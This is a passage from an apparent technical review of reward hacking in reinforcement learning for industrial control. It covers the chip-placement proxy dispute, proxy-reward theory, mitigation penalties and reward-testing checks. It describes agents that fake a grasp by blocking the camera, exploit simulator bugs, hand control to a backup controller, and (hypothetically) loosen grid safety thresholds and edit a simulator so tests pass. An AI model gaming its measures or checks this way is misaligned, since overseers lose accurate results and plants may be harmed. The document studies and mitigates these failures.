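The middle line was supposed to guide the agent towards dangerous situations. Instead, the simulated worker walked in front of the robot until its laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped away so that the robot restarted, and repeated this until the 30-second time limit. In some cases this stalled the simulation completely.

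A collision ends the attempt, so a long series of near misses can earn more than a collision. If the simulator took 20 steps per second, an attempt would last up to 600 steps, and an average of 0.3 points per step would add up to 180, more than most collisions earn. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the same near misses would be worth at most 30 points, less than a collision in the first six seconds. The paper gives neither the step length nor the discount factor, so near misses may have been the best policy or just easier to find.

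The researchers first added a rule that ended an attempt if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for too long without a collision. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then changed the reward to zero at every step except the last, when the agent received the *highest* risk score of the whole attempt. Repeated near misses no longer added up, and the researchers found no further reward hacking. The average run times, in hours and minutes, also fell:

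| Starting position | No scanner: sum → maximum | 1.25 m scanner: sum → maximum | 2 m scanner: sum → maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 47:47 → 33:49 | 42:13 → 34:23 | 47:50 → 25:34 |
| Head-on | 64:43 → 52:40 | 77:03 → 42:47 | 48:44 → 28:28 |
| Robot behind worker | 52:51 → 37:24 | 77:45 → 34:57 | 50:16 → 19:41 |

The savings range from 19% to 61%. Run times also fell when there was no scanner, and the agent could not trigger the scanner's emergency stop. Part of the saving therefore has another cause. The agents may have reached collisions sooner and so ended more attempts early.

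The new reward also made the agent better at its task: the agent caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the agent with the summed reward did so in 19. But a safety tester wants to find every kind of flaw, and neither reward gives the agent extra credit for finding a new kind. When the robot started behind the worker and the 2 m scanner was on, the agent with the maximum reward found only five of nine types of collision, while random movement found seven. Huck and colleagues suggest adding a reward for collisions that differ from earlier ones.

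A drawback of the maximum reward is that it arrives only at the end. An untested alternative is to reward the agent each time the risk reaches a new high, by the amount it exceeds the previous high. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the same maximum, and the agent gets feedback sooner. The agent would need to observe the highest risk so far, because the next reward depends on it.

Agents can also collect a reward repeatedly by letting their progress be reversed, as in the rework loop on the welding line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes an example from a combat video game. The agents were supposed to defeat an enemy team and earned points for damage. Some enemies had regenerating shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

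### Fooling the measurement

A reward can describe the goal correctly and still depend on a measurement that the agent can influence. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and the agent learned from their choices instead of a written reward formula.

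All the clips showed the scene from a single angle. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. The camera-based reward in the USB experiments by Schoettler and colleagues had a similar weakness on a real robot.

Another case in the collection used laboratory hardware. The researchers used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but the search also maximised a score. It configured switches on a circuit board to try to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The researchers deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to the target frequency and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample (50 cycles at the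 target frequency).

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers checked its output with an oscilloscope, the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. It had no steady signal of its own, but the signals it picked up were stable enough over the two-millisecond sample to score well. A longer sample, or a second test away from the computers, might have exposed the problem.

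A simulation of the circuit alone would have contained no stray radio signals. Training on real equipment avoids simulator bugs, but it also lets the search use physical effects that nobody planned for.

### Exploiting the simulator

Dharna and colleagues distinguish faults in the reward from faults in the training environment, but note that the two overlap. In one of their simulated cases, researchers looked for as many ways as possible for a humanoid robot to move forward. They classified the movements by how much time each foot spent touching the ground. The standard version of the task ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, and the researchers removed this rule to see what would happen.

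The researchers had assumed that the robot could not move forward without its feet touching the ground. Without the height limit, it fell over immediately and slid along on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. The limit had been an unwritten part of the task description. Restoring it would prevent the sliding, but would also hide other unusual movements that might be useful.

Fixing one flaw may lead agents to exploit another. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team won by running away across an endless floor. Researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later in training, agents found errors in the simulated physics that let them push objects out through the walls.

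Agents can also exploit errors in a learned simulator. Two researchers trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, but these worked only because the network's predictions were wrong in those situations, and they fail in the real game. An agent trained in a digital twin could similarly exploit an error in the twin's model of a pump or a furnace. The cooling controller in the trials by Luo and colleagues had some protection against this, because it gave lower scores to settings on which its ten networks disagreed.

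Another example from the combat game with the regenerating shields may be relevant to industry. The researchers were training agents to control a team, and the agents' rewards rose during training. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw the teams leaving the area where the agents had control. The game's built-in controller, which was quite good, then took over and won the fights. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in controller no longer took over.

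Many industrial systems also hand control back to a conventional rule-based controller when something goes wrong. If a learning agent continues to earn rewards while that controller runs the plant, it may learn to trigger the handover. Pausing the reward during a handover can fail when rewards are negative, as with energy costs, because the agent can then avoid further losses by giving up control. Engineers can at least check whether handovers become more frequent during training.

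An agent that sets a learner's training conditions can also exploit its reward. In another simulated robotics experiment, one agent changed the resistance of a robot's joints to create useful practice for a learner. It earned more reward the further the learner fell behind a second agent, because a large gap was supposed to indicate a task that was hard but possible. The first agent seemed to distinguish the learner from the second agent and gave the learner much harder conditions, which widened the gap without teaching the learner anything. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart.

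### Chip placement: a disputed case

A computer chip has large components called *macros*, typically blocks of memory, and many more small logic gates. Designers place the macros before they lay out the wires. A good layout has short wires and low power use, and its signals arrive on time. Industrial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, which is far too long to repeat after every training episode.

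Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, therefore trained an agent at Google on quick estimates. The agent placed the macros one at a time and earned nothing until the last one was in position. A simpler algorithm then placed the groups of logic gates, and the agent received

$$R = -\big(\text{wire length} + w_C \times \text{congestion} + w_D \times \text{density}\big).$$

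Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out how Google's software calculates these terms. It estimates the wire length of each connection by drawing the smallest box around the points to be joined and adding the box's width and height, ignoring any detours the wire may need. Density is the average for the most crowded tenth of the chip's grid squares. Congestion is the estimated demand for wiring space, averaged over the worst 5% of values. The formula does not include power use or timing.

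Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours their method produced chip layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers in all key metrics. They based this on final measurements from design software, not on the reward. On all five blocks in their main comparison, the worst timing violation was smaller than in the engineers' layouts, but the total of all timing violations was larger on three. Google used the agent's layouts in one of its AI chips.

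#### How well the estimates predict the final chip

Cheng and colleagues tested whether layouts with a lower proxy cost (the negative of the reward) also turn out better in the end. Their first study used a 45-nanometre test chip. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a 7-nanometre version of the chip and 30 layouts. They have since updated the paper to cover events up to November 2025.

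Both studies use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. If two layouts are picked at random and there are no ties, the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result with probability $(1+\tau)/2$, which is no better than chance when $\tau$ is zero.

| Final measure | First study: $\tau$ (probability) | Updated study: $\tau$ (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of finished wiring | 0.257 (63%) | 0.402 (70%) |
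| Power use | 0.048 (52%) | 0.320 (66%) |
| Worst timing violation | 0.200 (60%) | 0.051 (53%) |
| Total timing violation | 0.048 (52%) | 0.090 (55%) |

With 30 layouts, a correlation of up to about 0.25 could easily arise by chance. The updated study is therefore good evidence that the proxy correlates with wiring and power, but not that it correlates with timing.

#### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) respond that the first study found that proxy cost correlated weakly but positively with every final measure except area, which their method treats as a fixed limit. They add that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real goal. They also object that the study considered one chip with outdated technology and included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of the results. Goldie and colleagues say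 that the weights on congestion and density probably needed adjusting for the older technology, and that researchers working on another placement tool found that similar estimates do correlate with final quality.

The objection about the cut-off is partly valid. A proxy may distinguish bad layouts from good ones even if it can't rank the good ones, and a study of only good layouts would not show this. But a well-trained agent mostly chooses among good layouts, so that is also where the proxy's accuracy matters most.

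The reply also criticises the wider comparison between Google's method, now called AlphaChip, and its rivals. According to the reply, Cheng and colleagues did not train the agent on other chips first, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and stopped some training runs too early.

For the updated study, the researchers used Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting programs and twice the suggested number of training rounds. They also added 7-nanometre test chips. On Google's public test chip, their agents reached a lower proxy cost than Google's published reference, which suggests the agents were trained properly. However, the new correlation test still covers only one chip, and only layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0.

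#### Low cost and poor timing

The updated study compares several placement methods on three chip designs, each in three technologies. The disagreement between proxy and outcome is especially clear for one large design in 45-nanometre technology:

| Layout | Proxy cost | Wiring (m) | Power (mW) | Total timing violation (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
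| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

Simulated annealing is a conventional search method that makes many small changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one so that it can go on to find a better one. It had the lowest proxy cost but the largest timing violation, while the human expert had the highest proxy cost and the smallest violation. Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine combinations, but AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in six.

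The choice of weights affects these rankings. Mirhoseini and colleagues give the congestion and density weights as 0.01 each, whereas the released software uses 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. With both weights at 0.5, wire length makes up 7% of the pre-trained AlphaChip layout's cost in the table. At 0.01 it would make up 79%, assuming the published method scales the three terms in the same way.

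The lower weights would also give the human layout a score of 0.078 and the AlphaChip layout 0.084. Lower is better, so the ranking would reverse and agree with the final measurements. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on these two weights, although this does not prove that the lower ones are right, because an agent trained with them would have produced a different layout.

#### Evidence from chips in use

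Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison in 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by their final measurements without knowing who or what had produced them. The agent's layout ranked first most often, ahead of the human experts and two commercial tools. Google has since used AlphaChip for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its AI chips. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the criticisms and upheld the work in September 2024, with an addendum.

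Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison because the designs are secret. The two sides have therefore tested the method mostly on different chips, and both sets of results could be correct. Google's engineers also don't rely on the reward alone. *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark for agents in practical tasks, describes designers refining the agent's layouts by hand. An agent trained on a weak proxy can still be useful if it quickly generates candidates for engineers to check with better tools.

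This evidence shows that the proxy may omit too much, particularly timing, but it doesn't show an agent exploiting a specific loophole, as the brick-flipping agent did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimising this proxy is not a sound way to design chips. Their public test cases support that conclusion better than they support any claim about Google's own chips.

The difficulty persists in more recent work. *DiversePlace* (2026) notes that learned placement methods commonly train on the box-based estimate of wire length because the final measures take too much computation to use during training. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that placement quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and room for wiring. It favours learning a reward from human experts' layouts, which might capture requirements that nobody has written into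 a formula.

### Where the cases arose

| Setting | Cases |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Flipped brick, hand in front of the camera, sliding humanoid, hide-and-seek, both combat-game exploits, imitation video game, unfair practice conditions |
| Simulation running a real controller's code | Near misses with the mobile robot |
| Laboratory hardware | Radio circuit, USB plug with a camera-based reward |
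| Design software, with some layouts used in manufactured chips | Chip placement (disputed) |
| Live plant | None |

The agents that emptied waste containers early and the cooling agents that ran no chillers also did so in simulation. None of the cases here comes from a live plant, but this is weak evidence that plants are safe from reward hacking.

One likely reason is that few learning agents have run a plant for long, as Mayerhoff and Schmidt showed in their review. Engineers can also notice an exploit in simulation and change the reward before the agent reaches the plant. Live trials usually add limits and a fallback controller, which give the agent fewer opportunities to exploit the reward.

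Industrial cases may also be underreported. Researchers lose little by publishing a video of a robot flipping a brick, while a company has few reasons to publicise a controller that wasted energy or damaged a machine. Staff might also record such an incident as a sensor fault or poor tuning.

The two closest examples from working equipment are ambiguous. Luo and colleagues welcomed the way their cooling controller worked around a mismatch between two thermometers, and Lademann and colleagues could not tell how much of their heating controller's odd behaviour the reward caused.

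## Why a better optimiser can make a flawed reward worse

A packing machine can run at three speeds. At higher speeds, it packs more units per hour but also scraps more. Each scrapped unit costs as much as three packed units earn, so the true value of an hour is the number packed minus three times the number scrapped.

| Speed | Packed (proxy reward) | Scrapped | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80 | 0 | 80 |
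| Medium | 100 | 4 | 88 |
| Fast | 120 | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the engineers reward the agent only for packed units. Moving from slow to medium raises both the proxy and the true value, but moving from medium to fast raises the proxy by 20 and lowers the true value by 28.

An agent that has discovered only the slow and medium speeds will settle on medium, which is the best choice. A better optimiser, such as one that explores more or trains for longer, will find the fast speed and do worse than an agent that always runs at the slow speed. Engineers who checked the reward formula against records of slow and medium running would have found nothing wrong with it.

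### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

$J$ is the expected return, so switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Switching the machine from medium to fast has this effect. If the machine had only its two lower speeds, the rewards would be unhackable.

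The answer therefore depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step, but no assumptions about how the plant behaves.

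Random choices matter because they create policies that mix the fixed speeds. Suppose the engineers cut scrap at the fast speed to 10 units, giving it a true value of 90. Both rewards now rank the three speeds in the same order. But an agent that runs slow 45% of the time and fast 55% of the time packs 102 units on average. It scores higher than steady medium running on the proxy (102 against 100) but lower on true value (85.5 against 88).

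The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, every true reward has at least one different, non-trivial proxy that never reverses its ranking of them, but the engineers' formula may not be that proxy. In one example from the paper, a robot cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room then scores higher than cleaning both of the others.

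Under this strict definition, the 2.5 units lost in the mixed-speed example count as much as a wrecked machine. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem means that engineers can't certify an imperfect formula as safe for every possible policy, but it doesn't estimate how often or how badly training goes wrong.

### Where the turning point comes from

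Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises at first and then falls. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Suppose a line packs boxes and bottles equally often, and the agent chooses how often to run each at high speed. Let $x$ be the share of box runs at high speed and $y$ the share of bottle runs. Running boxes fast adds 2 packed units. Running bottles fast adds 1 but causes breakages that subtract 2 from the true value. The proxy is $2x + y$ and the true value is $2x - y$. Each policy is a point $(x, y)$ in a square. Training starts in the middle and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

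| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the gains from boxes outweigh the losses from bottles. Once every box run is fast, the agent can raise the proxy only by running more bottles fast, which lowers the true value.

The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the solid improves both at first. Training has to change direction whenever it reaches a face, and the true reward may then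 start to fall. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases during training, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows as this gain shrinks.

This leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the two directions is at most $\theta$, training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert,$$

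where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the steepest gain possible when no face is in the way. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) On the packing line the steepest gain is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.79. The gain is 2.24 before the edge and 1 after it, and training stops at the edge, where the true value peaks. An engineer who wrongly put the angle at 20 degrees or less would get a threshold of 0.76 and carry on too long.

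Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem, because it is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. The falls were milder in agents with a lower discount factor. A higher discount factor helps with delayed rewards but may also make a flawed reward more harmful.

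The rule is hard to use in a plant because nobody has written down the true reward, so the angle to it can't be calculated. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Experiments with more capable agents

In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested the same concern in more realistic simulators. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, each with a known true reward, and trained neural networks on them. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

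| Environment | Faulty proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls self-driving cars joining a motorway. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Cars controlled by small neural networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there.

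Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and a merging car slows all 21 to 27. If the car waits on the slip road instead, the average speed is higher, at 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6 metres per second, but that car never arrives. The switch from merging to blocking was abrupt, so an engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

The researchers varied three other capabilities, each in a different environment. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy return roughly unchanged but lowered the true return. In the video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then reduced it. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections gave the agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward.

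These five failures out of nine show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the proxies to be faulty. The blood glucose case is also debatable. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, and its true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost, and many patients would prefer that outcome.

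In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the difference between them. A good correlation in plant records is therefore, on its own, weak protection against this kind of exploitation.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on that correlation, starting from a trusted policy such as an existing controller. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

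Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from what the trusted policy normally does:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The penalty is largest for behaviour that is common under the new policy but rare under the trusted one.

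If the trusted policy on the original packing machine runs slow 50% of the time, medium 49% and fast 1%, the correlation is 0.67 and $\lambda$ is about 7.7.

| Policy | Packed | Penalty | Packed minus penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90.2 | 0 | 90.2 | 83.7 |
| Always medium | 100 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 88 |
| Always fast | 120 | 76.4 | 43.6 | 60 |

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that any policy with a higher penalised score than the trusted policy also has a higher true return. Running at medium speed has a higher penalised score than the trusted policy, while running fast has a much lower one.

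The penalty can also block real improvements. If running fast scrapped only 2 units an hour, it would be worth 114, far more than any alternative. The same calculation would still give it a penalised score of 84.4, below the trusted policy's 90.2, because the penalty is large for a speed the trusted policy hardly ever uses.

A simpler penalty compares only the actions that the agent and the trusted policy choose in each state, but small differences in actions can build up. In a blood glucose simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the trusted policy, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. In this version of the task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin, roughly the reverse of the 2022 set-up. The $\chi^2$ penalty also takes into account the states that the policy reaches.

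The table gives median true returns from five training runs, in thousands. All are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

With the full penalty, the agents improved on the trusted policy by about 85% as much as agents trained on the true reward did, but by only about 11% as much in the epidemic simulator. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several penalty weights and reported the one with the best true return. Plant operators without a written true reward can't choose the weight that way or calculate $r$ exactly.

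A later method from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a worst-case reward. It had better worst-case performance and more stable results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Rejecting suspicious experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop an agent from learning to exploit a reward without tying it to a trusted policy. The agent first learns from data that contain no exploits. When it later receives a reward that differs clearly from what it would have predicted, the program takes these steps:

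1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward and future return.
3. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

The researchers tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with added false sources of reward, such as a sensor that malfunctions at high speed. Ordinary agents exploited these sources, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

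Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether a penalty like the one from Laidlaw and colleagues could have worked in the grid worlds. Often, no penalty weight ranked the desired policy above both the cautious starting policy and the exploiting one. In one of the four worlds, this was true in all ten runs.

However, the check depends on the early data, and without them it did no better than ordinary training. It also cannot correct a formula that already rewards the wrong thing. On the packing machine, it might reject a trick that triggers the unit counter without packing anything, because nothing similar earned a reward in the early data. It probably would not reject the fast speed, because the agent has already learned to value packed units but never learned that scrap is costly.

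Most of the tests also scored the copies in the true simulator. In one grid world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the method worked only because that simulator recorded which plants were really wet. A factory would need a similarly reliable model to use the method.

### From poor results to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a capable agent with a flawed objective would do far worse than an agent that acts at random. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for its proxy. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

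$$\frac{D}{p}$$

bits of information about the true reward. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. $D$ grows with the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of an agent that pursues an arbitrary goal.

If acceptable performance is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 (allowing for its variation), $D$ is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is also 2.3 bits if the agent can reach any outcome, but it rises to 2.3 million bits if each outcome is attainable only one time in a million, because the reward must then rank many alternatives correctly. For a software agent whose outcomes are long, detailed histories, Marklund and colleagues put the minimum at millions or billions of terabytes.

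In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random could hardly make these changes.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same group. This assumption fits most plants poorly, since a tank one degree hotter is usually about as safe as before. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with even a crude proxy can improve on the starting point if its optimisation is suitably limited.

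### How much this matters for small controllers

A plant controller may be unlikely to find a damaging policy if it is small, has few actions and starts from a rule that already works. Some evidence supports this. The true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, and four of the nine faulty proxies tested in 2022 did no harm even with large networks. The reactor agents that could only adjust a recipe behaved similarly under three different rewards. Hard limits outside the reward also cap the damage.

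The argument that the agent has few actions is the weakest part of the reply. The epidemic agent had only three (tighten the restrictions, relax them or leave them unchanged), and larger networks still learned a policy that scored well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Three actions in 100 distinguishable states also allow $3^{100}$ fixed policies, far too many to inspect. The reply is much more convincing when the agent chooses from ten complete recipes, because engineers can try all ten and check whether the reward ranks them sensibly.

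Smaller networks tended to be safer in the 2022 experiments, but no single size was safe across tasks. The researchers' examples of acceptable behaviour came from a network with one layer of 4 units for the average-speed proxy, and from one with two layers of 96 units for another proxy on the same stretch of road. An engineer can't tell in advance where the threshold lies for a new plant.

A good starting rule helps only if something keeps the agent near it. PPO limits each update, but thousands of small updates can still move the policy far from that rule. If the rule is already well tuned, little true value may be left to gain, so further increases in the proxy are more likely to come from the proxy's flaws. On the packing machine, an agent that starts at medium speed can earn more reward only by running fast.

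The reply is therefore reasonable for a controller that engineers have already tested, but not for its successor. A company may later install a larger network, train it for longer in a faster simulator or give it control of more valves, while keeping the old reward formula because it has worked for years. Each of these changes can let the new agent reach policies that the old one never found.

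## Testing a reward function before and during training

Engineers can test a reward formula before any agent trains on it, and again before giving it to a more capable agent. One way is to score recorded runs with the formula, which takes seconds per run, while training an agent can take days. Few engineers seem to run such tests. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. They found that 22 had refined their reward by trial and error and 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent, but only two had used it to score example runs.

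### Score known behaviour before training

Suppose the agent on a packing line earns 1 point per box and loses 5 points per jam. The engineers take a few shifts from plant records or a simulator and calculate what each would earn:

| Behaviour | Boxes | Jams | Score | Score if only full boxes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current controller, normal shift | 400 | 10 | 350 | 350 |
| Line stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
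| Belt always at full speed | 520 | 60 | 220 | 220 |
| Half-filled boxes | 600 | 12 | 540 | −60 |

The fault is obvious at once, because filling boxes halfway earns far more reward than working a normal shift. If the engineers weigh each box and reward only full ones, the normal shift earns the most.

A good agent should score higher than the current controller. Scoring a stopped line reveals whether the reward consists only of penalties, such as for energy use, because doing nothing then scores best. If a constant action scores as well as the current controller, the reward may omit something the controller handles. Operators can suggest undesirable tricks to test, and earlier sections describe others, such as endless rework, hovering just short of the goal and handing control to a backup system.

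Calculating each total twice, with and without the agent's discount factor, shows whether discounting changes the ranking. If it does, as it did for the part in the curing oven, the formula may be fine and the discount factor too low.

Wegmann and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Jaensch and colleagues to develop rewards in small steps, each of which has to pass test cases. The table above could serve as a set of such tests, and engineers could rerun them whenever someone edits a weight, adds a valve to the agent's controls or installs a larger network. The tests catch only tricks that someone has thought of, so they might have missed the upside-down Lego brick.

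### Check how much risk the reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar tests to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared the total reward for a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with the total for staying parked. Nine of the ten papers they studied most closely gave enough detail to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine the drive that crashed scored higher.

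They then asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. The test needs a safe option $B$ and a gamble that ends either well ($C$) or badly ($A$). With $G$ for the total reward, the gamble and the safe option score the same when the chance $p$ of a good ending satisfies

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A).$$

Under all nine reward functions, a car would earn more reward by driving than by parking even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so they describe the rewards as written and may not match what the agents learned.

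The same test works on the packing line. Suppose running faster either raises a shift to 500 boxes with 10 jams (450 points) or breaks the gripper halfway, after 250 boxes and 11 jams (195 points). A normal shift earns 350, so

$$p = \frac{350-195}{450-195} \approx 0.61.$$

Running faster earns more on average even if it breaks the gripper in 39% of shifts. If the managers would accept a breakdown in at most 1% of these faster shifts, the penalty for each breakdown would have to be about 9,750 points.

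An inexperienced agent might learn to stop the line to avoid a penalty that large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to full value as the agent improves. A fixed speed limit outside the reward may be simpler.

These two tests belong to a list of eight sanity checks. The packing-line examples below are not from the paper:

| Check | Example on the packing line |
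|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of working instead of a result | A bonus for high belt speed |
| Wrong ranking: a clearly worse run scores higher | Half-filled boxes earn 540, a normal shift 350 |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Breakdowns in 39% of shifts are acceptable |
| Loophole: a trained agent's bad habit raises its score | The score falls when engineers edit the habit out of a recorded run |
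| Missing outcome | No term for gripper wear |
| Redundant terms | A jam penalty and a downtime penalty both charge for the same stoppage |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjusted the weights until one algorithm ran well |
| Incomplete description | Nobody recorded the discount factor, the step length or when an episode ends |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward and a failure on the others as a warning. They found clear cases of shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers they studied closely, only one fully described the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

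### Compare the reward with experts' rankings

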